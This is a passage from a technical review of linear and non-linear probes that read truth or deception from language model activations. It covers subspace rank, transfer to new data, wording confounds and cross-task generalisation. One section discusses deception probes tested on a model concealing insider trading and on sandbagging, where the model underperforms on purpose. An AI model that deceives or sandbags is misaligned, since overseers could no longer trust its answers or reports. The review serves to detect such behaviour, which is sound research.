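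For the same model and dataset, the estimated number of dimensions can differ by a factor of ten depending on the criterion. On TruthfulQA, partial least squares performed best with three dimensions in GPT-2 and five in Qwen2-7B. After 32 rounds of removal on the same dataset, Cho and colleagues could still train probes with AUROCs of 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.75 on Qwen2-7B. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used a causal criterion in *From Directions to Cones*. They searched for up to five perpendicular directions that change a model's yes/no answers, and found all five in the larger models.

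The choice of labels also affects the measured rank, since the effective rank near two that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found depended on adding a third class. With few labelled examples, a sweep tends to favour a low k because the data cannot support more directions, but a removal count can be inflated because each classifier misses more of δ. Wider activations leave more directions to remove, which may partly explain why Boxo and colleagues counted more in larger models.

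Even punctuation can change the apparent rank. Vicidomini measured the gap between the single axis and the full probe in six models. The gap averaged 0.094 with the full stop at the end of each sentence and 0.016 without it. A researcher who left out the full stop could have concluded that truth is one-dimensional in nearly every model, when the axis was mostly detecting which word came last.

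## When a smaller subspace transfers better, and when it loses the signal

Discarding dimensions helps a probe transfer if they carry cues that stop predicting truth on new data, but hurts if they carry part of a truth signal that remains predictive. It is often impossible to tell which case applies from the training labels alone.

### An example with two features

The earlier formula for the AUROC of a direction w, which assumes normally distributed classes with a shared within-class covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, has a short derivation. If we pick one true and one false statement at random, the difference between their scores has mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

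AUROC = Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀΣw)).

*Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Metric for Linear Classifiers* (Hassan, Huttunen and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to estimate a classifier's AUROC from its training data. The method works only if new data follow the same distribution. To study transfer, we take w from the training data but δ and Σ from the new data.

In a simple example, two features have uncorrelated noise of variance 1. Along a general truth feature, true statements average 2 units higher than false ones in both the training data and the new data. Along a surface feature, they average 3 units higher in the training data but 1 unit lower in the new data. So δ is (2, 3) in the training data and (2, −1) in the new data. With this kind of noise, the mean difference and discriminant analysis both give w = (2, 3), as does logistic regression if the data are plentiful.

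| Probe | Direction w | AUROC, training data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probe | (2, 3) | 0.995 | 0.58 |
| General feature only | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Surface feature only | (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Best probe for the new data | (2, −1) | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The rank-1 probe on the general feature is nearly as good on the new data as any probe could be, but nothing in the training data would lead us to choose it. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves that no classifier's AUROC can exceed Φ(J/√2) under these assumptions, where J = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). In the training data J is √13, so the maximum is 0.995, which the full probe already reaches. Cross-validation on the training data would rule out using the general feature alone, because that lowers the AUROC to 0.92.

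Restricting the probe to the top principal component doesn't help either. If the classes are equally common, the training activations have variance 4.25 along (2, 3) and 1 in the perpendicular direction. The top component is therefore parallel to (2, 3), and the probe still scores 0.58 on the new data. If there were also a third feature unrelated to truth, such as topic, with variance 9, the top component would lie along that feature and the probe would score at chance on both datasets.

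Removing a surface feature can also be a mistake. If its gap in the new data is s, the full probe's AUROC is Φ((4 + 3s) / √26). At s = 0, the feature only adds noise, and the AUROC is 0.78. In this example, the full probe beats the general feature alone once s exceeds about 1.07, roughly a third of the surface feature's original gap.

The polarity-sensitive direction t_P is a cue that reverses when a probe trained on affirmative statements is applied to negated ones. It tracks the exclusive or (XOR) of "true" and "negated", which holds when exactly one of the two does. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Samuel Marks that models often represent XORs of features linearly. If one feature never varies in the training data, a probe can't distinguish the other feature from the XOR, and the two give opposite answers once the first feature changes.

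The paper also offers a reason why probes might generalise anyway. In its toy network, reading the XOR takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading the plain feature, so a penalty on the weights favours the plain feature. That would help probes transfer without any reduction in rank. However, this requires the XOR to be the weaker signal, and in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B t_P is the stronger one.

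### Similarity between probes

The formula also shows what a transferable probe must share with the best probe for the new data, w* = Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting δ = Σw* gives

AUROC = Φ((J/√2) × c), where c = wᵀΣw* / √((wᵀΣw)(w*ᵀΣw*)).

The quantity c is a cosine similarity that gives little weight to directions along which activations barely vary. In the example, c is 0.12 for the full probe and 0.89 for the general feature.

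In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured almost the same quantity for pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the covariance of all the test activations instead of the within-class covariance. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but the formula provides much of that explanation for normally distributed classes. Two probes that look nearly perpendicular by ordinary cosine similarity may therefore rank statements similarly. Finding w* requires labels from the new data, so c can explain a probe's transfer but can't predict it for unlabelled material.

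### Selecting components for deception probes

Yoo and Skapars's deception experiments tested whether there is a subspace that transfers well, and whether anyone can find it without labels from the new data. Their small training set had 172 deceptive and 59 honest role-playing responses after they dropped the ambiguous ones. They averaged the activations over each response at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Ying and colleagues had found best for transfer between domains, and kept the top 100 principal components.

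In the first of three test sets, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this and must confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third covers sandbagging, where the model follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks.

To find a subspace that transfers, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search for each test set:

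1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each unused component in turn. Train a logistic regression on the role-playing data using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the test set.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The search stopped at an average of 15 components for the trader's reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The table covers the two harder test sets.

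| Components available to the probe | Trader's reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model's ratings | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Probes trained on the test sets' own labels did only a little better than the last row. The confirmations provide little evidence about selection, because the full probe already scored 0.874 there and the highest-variance components did about as well as the greedily chosen ones.

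The last row is an upper bound on what selection might achieve, not an estimate of performance on unfamiliar data. The search used labelled examples from the test set to choose among possible subsets of components (about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for 15 out of 100). Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on other examples from that set, so the result isn't ordinary overfitting. Anyone with such labels could more simply train a new probe.

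The search could also succeed without finding anything general. With only 231 training responses, the role-playing data give poor estimates of many components' weights. Some components that separate the test classes will get a weight with the right sign by luck, and the search will keep them.

The published selections partly support this worry. The lists for the trader's reports and the confirmations have no component in common, although both concern insider trading. Five components appear in more than one of the three lists, but random lists of the same lengths would share about four. A common subspace could still exist, because a greedy search can pick different members of a group of nearly interchangeable components. But the results show only that each test set has a good subspace, and don't yet show that there is a single subspace for deception.

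### Choosing without test labels

The simplest rules for choosing components failed on the harder sets, as the two-feature example suggests. The role-playing probe's 15 most heavily used components included the eight with the highest variance. The greedy searches chose only two of the ten highest-variance components, the sixth and the ninth. Choosing by training labels or by variance favoured components that were useful for role-playing but not elsewhere. Variance is a poor guide in other data too. When Ying and colleagues plotted several of their datasets along the top principal components, true and false statements were mixed.

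Choosing components using test labels can also pick the wrong ones. Yoo and Skapars ranked components by how heavily a probe trained on the test set relied on them, then trained a probe on the role-playing data using only the top ones. This worked well for the trader's reports but gave an AUROC below chance on sandbagging. This can happen when a feature, like the surface feature in the example, separates the new classes well but in the opposite direction, so the weights learned from the training data push the probe's scores the wrong way.

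Interpreting the components worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings. They told it to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. On the trader's reports, a probe on those 19 closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy search. On sandbagging, it closed 25%.

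One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and the greedy search had chosen it for both harder test sets. But the search had also chosen another component for both sets, which contrasted talk of illness and medical leave with talk of project status. The language model reasonably rated that component 3.

The 19 components selected using the ratings beat both the 19 with the highest variance and the 81 left over. Both alternatives contain many of the high-variance components that the role-playing probe relied on, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ratings themselves helped or whether avoiding those components was enough. Random sets of 19 would have been a useful control. The results also come from only one model and one training set.

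A small subspace might also help when labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues found that, when tested on the same kind of data, a probe on three partial least squares dimensions did better than the full probe with 200 labels or fewer, but worse with 500 or more. Yoo and Skapars trained on 231 responses, which is close to the lower figure. But the small number of dimensions can't fully explain their results, because equally small sets of high-variance components did not help on the harder tests.

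A researcher could instead fix the subspace in advance, as with the plane of truth and polarity. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares a probe on such a plane with one on the full activation in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using four kinds of lie that differ from the training examples. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 on each of the four test sets at both layers. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, both probes ranked lies and honest answers almost completely backwards, with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.15. Fixing the plane doesn't prevent such a reversal if the direction learned within it reverses. The more flexible quadratic probe did no better on these lies, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16.

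### Labels that rule out simple shortcuts

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the surface cues from the labels instead of from the activations. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, a probe trained to predict correctness can score well by detecting length. Their labels, as described earlier, record whether an added "True" or "False" is right about the model's own answer, which gives four classes. For a question about the capital of Australia, these would be:

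| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Right |
| Canberra | False | Wrong |
| Sydney | True | Wrong |
| Sydney | False | Right |

Every answer appears once with each label, so a probe can't predict the label from the answer's length, style or subject alone. The added word alone doesn't help either, because the four classes are equally common. To do better than chance, the probe needs information about how the answer and the word relate.

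Bhandari and colleagues collected answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, sampling 32 answers per question. They tested the probes, without retraining, on HaluEval, another set of questions, and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people, places and works. Their non-linear probe was a network with three small hidden layers. The table compares it with the same network trained in the usual way on "correct" and "incorrect" labels, and with whichever of three linear probes did best on each test, a choice that favours the linear probes.

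| Model and test set | Non-linear, four-class | Best linear, four-class | Non-linear, usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.607 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.672 | 0.585 |

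The non-linear four-class probe scored higher than both alternatives in five of the six tests. But on new TriviaQA questions, the usual labels gave higher scores for Gemma and Llama. This would be expected if probes trained on the usual labels exploit cues specific to TriviaQA. However, the probes also differ in where they read the activation. The four-class probe reads it at the added word, where the model may already be evaluating the answer, while the usual-label probe reads it at the end of the answer.

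### Transfer to rare facts

The same study is the main evidence against keeping only a few dimensions. For Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues projected the activations onto the k directions that accounted for most of their size in the TriviaQA training data, then retrained the non-linear probe. (These are close relatives of principal components, computed without first subtracting the mean.)

| Dimensions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
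|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not significant |

Cutting the activation to 256 dimensions barely reduced performance on any test. Below that, transfer to PopQA fell quickly, and at 16 dimensions it had disappeared, although the probe kept more than 70% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval. A researcher who tested only on those two sets might have concluded that 32 dimensions were enough.

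The lowest rows need careful reading because Bhandari and colleagues chose the layer separately for each k, and the chosen layer changed from 14 to 17 at 32 dimensions. The loss at 16 dimensions depends little on that choice, since PopQA scores were not significant at 12 of the 16 layers tested. At seven layers they were below 0.5, which means the probe ranked false statements above true ones more often than the reverse. With eight dimensions, the PopQA score at the chosen layer was 0.532, which is only slightly above chance but significant, though scores were significant at only five of the 16 layers.

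Incorrect labels probably explain little of the loss. Models sometimes replied to PopQA questions by asking which person or place the question meant, and the automatic marking counted these replies as wrong. They were rare in the training data, so the probe had few to learn from. But they made up only 4% of Gemma's PopQA replies, compared with 22% of Llama's.

The sweep shows that the useful directions are not among the largest few dozen in TriviaQA activations, but not that truth about rare facts occupies more than 100 dimensions. A single direction ranked 200th would produce the same result, because the probe would lose it at k = 128. Yoo and Skapars's greedy searches reached as far down as the 97th component but needed no more than about 15 in total. The two studies are therefore compatible. Both found that small subspaces chosen by size or variance transfer poorly to difficult material,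 but only Yoo and Skapars tried choosing them by how well they transfer.

### What the non-linear probe may be computing

Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probe may itself be combining the answer's correctness with the added word, which would weaken the case for both the labels and the extra flexibility. If c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and t is +1 for "True" and −1 for "False", then the label is the product ct, which is an XOR up to a change of sign. If the activations contained only c and t as separate directions, both classes would have the same mean and every linear probe would be at chance, but a probe with hidden layers could still multiply the two.

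That ability also brings back the shortcuts that the labels were meant to exclude. Suppose short and long answers are equally common, and short ones are correct 70% of the time and long ones 30%. Let a be +1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one. Then a equals c for 70% of answers, so the product at matches the label 70% of the time. Balancing the classes makes a on its own useless, but the product is still as useful as length was under the usual labels. The scheme protects a linear probe from this shortcut as long as the language model doesn't represent the product along its own direction, but it doesn't protect a non-linear probe.

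The linear probes' results show that the models themselves partly combine the answer's correctness with the added word. Discriminant analysis could not have reached 0.61 to 0.71 on new TriviaQA questions if the models encoded the two only separately. The non-linear probe's further gain could come from reading a richer combined signal, or from multiplying the word by either correctness or a cue such as length. Its better transfer is evidence against the use of such a cue, but weak evidence, because the probes take their readings at different positions. Bhandari and colleagues propose training a probe on the usual labels at the added word, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the position. Testing the four-class probe on correct and incorrect answers of matched length would then show how much it relies on length.

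## Telling truth apart from wording

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by tracking a cue that merely accompanies truth, such as likely text, familiar phrasing, answer length or a particular word. Testing on held-out statements from the same source doesn't reveal this, because the cue works on them too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the cue and the truth determine each other exactly. A probe fitted only in contexts where the model follows its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer those instructions call for.

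We can tell whether a probe tracks truth or a wording cue only by testing it on statements where the two disagree. Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements did this for one cue, but other cues require different statements.

| What a probe might track | Statements that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likely text | Probable falsehoods, such as "The city of Paris is not in France." |
| A word such as "China" | Sets in which each word ends as many true statements as false ones |
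| Answer length | Correct and incorrect answers of matched length |
| Recall of a stored association | Falsehoods that the model has memorised |
| Common belief | Truths that most people reject |

Recall is the least obvious of these. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model sometimes hallucinates by recalling a spurious association, using much the same internal process as it uses to recall a fact. The paper found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. A statement that puts Paris in Poland is false and also involves no stored association, so it cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for recall.

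*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a little evidence on common belief. Its probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. But that probe did not test present-day beliefs, and two nearly perpendicular probes can still rank statements similarly.

### Predicting truth from the words alone

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well a classifier can predict truth without a language model. The classifier receives only the words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of characters in each statement. It learns from the same kind of labelled statements as the probe. Garg calls its test accuracy the floor. A probe that scores no higher than the floor gives no evidence of anything beyond wording. The table shows floors for some of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, with training and test statements from the same dataset.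 Chance accuracy is about 0.50.

| Dataset | Floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated city locations | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |

The number comparisons are the clear failure, and it is easy to see why. A linear classifier can give each number word a weight that grows with the number, positive in first place and negative in second. (The word pair "than ninety" marks a second number.) The score for "x is larger than y" is then roughly

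size(x) − size(y),

which is positive exactly when the statement is true. A probe could do the same with activations that encode only the sizes of the numbers, so a high score within this dataset says almost nothing about truth.

The city floors are slightly below chance, perhaps because each city appears in one true and one false statement. If a random split puts the true one in the training set and the false one in the test set, a classifier that has learned to associate the city's name with "true" will mislabel the test statement.

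Transfer to a new dataset is a better test, because the wording cues a probe learns from one dataset usually don't help it on another. The next table compares Garg's floors with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for mean-difference probes on LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Test data | Floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
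| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two results are far above what wording can explain, but they differ in how well they rule out a probe that detects likely text rather than truth. A probe for probability would also pass the affirmative test, but it would do much worse than chance on the negated translations, where true statements tend to be improbable. The second probe was also unlikely to learn probability from its training data, because probability's correlation with truth was 0.85 on affirmative city statements and −0.63 on negated ones. Accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 are therefore good evidence against both wording and likelihood, but the probes could still be tracking common belief.

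The floor is 0.00, below the 0.50 that guessing would get, because the cue has reversed. "x is smaller than y" is true when size(x) − size(y) is negative, so a classifier that carries its weights over from "larger than" gets every statement wrong. The 13B probe also gets almost every statement wrong, which suggests that it was tracking which number is larger. The 70B probe's accuracy is close to chance.

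The floor of 0.35 comes instead from memorisation. The negated city statements repeat every pair in the training data with "not" inserted and the label flipped. Garg's selected classifier, a set of decision trees, had memorised some of the pairs and so got their negations wrong, while a linear classifier stayed near chance at 0.47. A probe on activations could also memorise pairs, so the 70B probe's 0.37 might reflect memorisation as well as the polarity-sensitive direction. Testing the probe on negated statements about other cities would distinguish these two causes.

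Garg's floors may underestimate how much wording alone reveals, because a stronger text classifier might find more cues. They also include no world knowledge, so a probe can easily beat them by detecting that "Paris" and "France" go together. The floors therefore need to be combined with tests in which association and truth conflict.

### Surface cues in question-answering data

Wording often reveals more about whether a statement is true in datasets of written answers than in template sentences. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on six features of the answer alone, measuring negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. On a version of TruthfulQA with 790 pairs of answers, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features. Negation is partly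 a legitimate cue here, since the questions concern misconceptions and the right answer is often a denial.

In Cho and colleagues' rank sweep, a one-dimensional probe on GPT-2 reached 0.718 on TruthfulQA, and wording could account for most of that result. The comparison with the six-feature wording baseline is rough because the two studies used different selections of answers. The six features can't explain the AUROCs of about 0.9 reached with larger models, though a richer wording baseline might come closer. A low-rank probe can still rely on wording, because a wording cue that predicts the labels can end up in the first few partial least squares directions.

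The problem is much worse in HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a probe that tracked little except length would score very well. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.973.

Namjoo and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They repeatedly remove the pair of answers that most reinforces the overall difference in wording and refit the classifier, until its AUROC is no higher than a chosen target. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528. Repeating the rank sweep on those pairs would show how much its result depended on differences in wording.

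Length can also distort comparisons between tasks. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their statements get longer as the tasks get harder, so length may be part of the reason probes for the harder tasks work only in later layers.

### Reading the full stop or the answer word

The token that a probe reads can itself be a wording cue. Ending every sentence with a full stop removes this cue before the first layer, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5.

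Vicidomini removed the full stop, which made the answer the last token. The AUROC before the first layer rose to an average of 0.534, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549 across six models. Removing the full stop also nearly closed the gap between the single axis and the full probe, which made truth look one-dimensional. The gap was zero in one model and negative in another.

Vicidomini attributes this apparent simplicity to the identity of the answer word. That is probably part of the explanation, but 0.534 is a weak cue, and the activation at the answer word may also encode how unexpected the word was. Whatever the explanation, the choice of token greatly changes the fitted axis. The axes fitted with and without the full stop had a cosine similarity of only 0.474, which puts them about 62 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found that when they read activations at the last word instead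 of the punctuation, the top principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China", whether they were true or false.

Probing at the full stop only partly controls for the answer word, because attention can copy information about that word to the full stop in the first layer. Balancing the answer words between true and false statements keeps them from predicting whether a statement is true.

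### Altering the wording

Researchers can also change the wording and keep the meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements in five ways:

- one to five random typos;
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters up to every five;
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have.";
- machine translation into French and Spanish;
- negation, which flips the label.

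To measure how far each altered set had moved from ordinary text, they used perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of a statement. It is high when the model gives the tokens low probability. For one OLMo model, whose training data are public, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often short sequences from the statements occurred in those data.

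They tested ten OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on simple factual statements and three question-answering datasets. Two of their probes, a linear one and Azaria and Mitchell's small network, use the model's activations. The third method, P(True), uses the model's output. They gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

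On the unaltered simple statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). Across models, the slope for the small network ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Gemma-3-4B's slope was no larger than its reported uncertainty on any of the four datasets, which doesn't support Haller and colleagues' description of the decline as consistent across models. Their suggestion that larger models may be less robust is also weakly supported. They call the slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor because it equals the correlation. The slopes must therefore still depend on the units, and a model whose perplexities span a narrow range could have a steep slope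 after only a modest loss.

Two kinds of alteration did not fit the pattern for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the activation probes.

### Brittle knowledge or a brittle probe

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. Their best argument is that they trained new activation probes on each altered set, so a failure to transfer from clean text can't explain the decline. P(True), which needs no trained probe, also declined. The decline was also about as steep on exam questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

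But the procedure could also cause some of the decline. The researchers chose the layer using unaltered text, from at most six candidates, and kept it for the altered versions, although typos or odd word order might make the signal appear a few layers later. They also read only the last token, which reordering changes. Some alterations may also destroy the content. For example, a typo in an obscure name may make it impossible to tell which person or place the statement is about. And even if the model answered the original question correctly, it may not be able to answer the altered one.

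P(True) can't settle the matter, because it also declined on negated statements, while the activation probes did not. Evidently, the model's stated judgement can get worse even when probes can still read the truth from its activations. As Haller and colleagues point out, the negation result also suggests that the failures on negated statements described earlier came from the trained probes, not from a missing signal.

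Unusual wording probably weakens the truth signal at a fixed layer and token in the Llama and OLMo models. This is a narrower claim than saying that the models' knowledge is brittle. The experiments also don't test whether a few fixed directions withstand changes in wording better than a full probe, because none of them used a rank-restricted probe.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found a truth direction or subspace needs at least these controls:

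1. Train a wording-only classifier on the probe's own training statements and score it on the same test statements, including in transfer tests.
2. Keep every version of a fact, whether true, false, affirmative or negated, on the same side of the split, so that memorised pairs can neither raise the score nor reverse it.
3. End all statements with the same token, and balance the answer words between true and false statements.
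4. Score the statements by the model's own log-probability as a rival to the probe, on some sets where probability rises with truth and others where it falls.
5. Include misconceptions that the model has memorised and truths that few people believe.
6. After altering the wording, choose the layer again and check whether the model can still answer the question.
7. Run all these checks at the rank that the study recommends, because a small subspace can keep the cue and lose the truth.

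## Transfer across topics, tasks and kinds of truth

A probe that passes every control for wording on one kind of statement can still fail on another. This might be because the model encodes truth along separate directions for separate tasks, or because it has a general direction that training on a single dataset usually misses.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for separate directions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write answers to questions from seven datasets and used a language model to mark the answers. Three datasets mainly test factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two contain mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K), one covers biology (BioASQ) and one asks about a supplied passage (SQuAD). For each dataset, they trained a logistic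 regression on the full activation at the end of the answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

The probes for the three recall datasets worked on one another's questions. Most other pairs transferred poorly, and the biology and mathematics probes were especially isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues overstate the difference by calling this nearly orthogonal, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 have a good deal in common.

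They then tried several ways of combining tasks:

- A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.
- They took the six probes from the other tasks and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted sum. This also fell short of the seventh task's own probe.
- A probe trained on all seven tasks at once did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe.
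- A set of 16 small neural networks, with a gate that chose between them, did no better on an unseen task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

The drop on the unseen task is solid evidence that training on six varied tasks did not prepare a probe for a seventh. The other results support weaker conclusions about geometry than Azizian and colleagues draw. A shared truth feature can exist and still fail the weighted-sum test, because the best direction for a task also uses that task's own cues and cancels its particular noise. In the earlier example with two features, the general truth feature alone scored 0.92 on the training data, while the full probe scored 0.995.

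They also argue that if the probes had overlapped, they would have interfered with one another and their plain sum would have worked badly. But seven identical probes add up to a longer copy of the same probe, which ranks answers the same way. The sum of perpendicular probes can also work well. In the earlier example, where truth shifts statements about cities and chemistry along perpendicular axes, each topic's own probe is at chance on the other topic, but their sum, (1, 1), has an AUROC of 0.98 on both. So a direction can work on every task in a mixture whether or not the tasks share a truth feature.

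Poor transfer causes practical problems. Azizian and colleagues used the six training tasks to set a threshold meant to keep false positives (wrong answers that the probe accepts) at or below 30% on the seventh task.

| Method | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile across tasks | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
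| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the most cautious method stayed below the limit at the 80th percentile, and it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

More recent work also found low similarity between tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated mean-difference directions for ARC-Challenge (school science), the high-school biology part of the exam collection MMLU, and TruthfulQA. They used about 50 questions per dataset and five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarities between directions in the same model were all at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

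Their transfer results don't follow these similarities closely. The table shows how accuracy changed when they used the direction from ARC-Challenge to choose between candidate answers on other datasets. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
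|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology had a cosine similarity below 0.16, so they were nearly unrelated by that measure. Yet the ARC-Challenge direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, while biology's own direction did not raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the biology direction's failure to the small number of biology examples, which is plausible. But if that direction is too noisy to classify biology questions, its angle to another direction is weak evidence of how the model represents biology.

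### Easier and harder versions of the same task

A probe can still work when the subject changes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on single-operation sums, using layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about the locations of cities, including negated and joined ones. Sums and statements about cities share almost no vocabulary, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that each task has its own unrelated truth direction.

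The same probe did much worse on sums with two operations and worse again on sums with three. Even a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

Transfer was similarly poor between counting tasks. On statements about five cities, a probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57, while one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore carry information about whether a five-city count is right, but the two-city probe detects little of it. The pattern held in all four models tested.

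Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to keep track of intermediate results. The probe may also have learned the wrong thing from the two-city statements. In the published example, exactly two of the cities Paris and Marseille are in France, which is true because every listed city is in the country. A probe could learn to detect whether the cities and the country match, which is enough with two cities. With five, a statement that exactly two are in the country can be true even though the other three are not, so the overall degree of match no longer indicates truth. Including some true two-city statements with "exactly 1" or "exactly 0" in the training set would rule out this shortcut.

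The truth signal is also weaker for harder tasks. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in activations for simple statements about cities, but only about 1% for five-city counts and for sums. A probe trained on the easy statements is unlikely to give much weight to such a small component.

### Joint training on many datasets

Liu and colleagues argued early on for a general truth direction. A probe they trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged only 54% accuracy on other datasets, so they tested whether more varied training data would help. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, and tested on the other three: answering short factual questions, summarising articles and completing sentences.

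With LLaMA-2-7B-chat, logistic regression reached 69% on the unseen tasks and the mean difference reached 70%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. Mistral-7B did better, with 77% for the mean difference. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Adding the training portions of the test datasets raised logistic regression by 10 points, to 79%, but raised the mean difference by only one point. This suggests that logistic regression gains from cues specific to each dataset that the mean difference mostly can't use. These probes combined outputs from selected attention heads, which scored at least three points higher than the residual stream, so the exact figures don't apply to the probes in most later studies.

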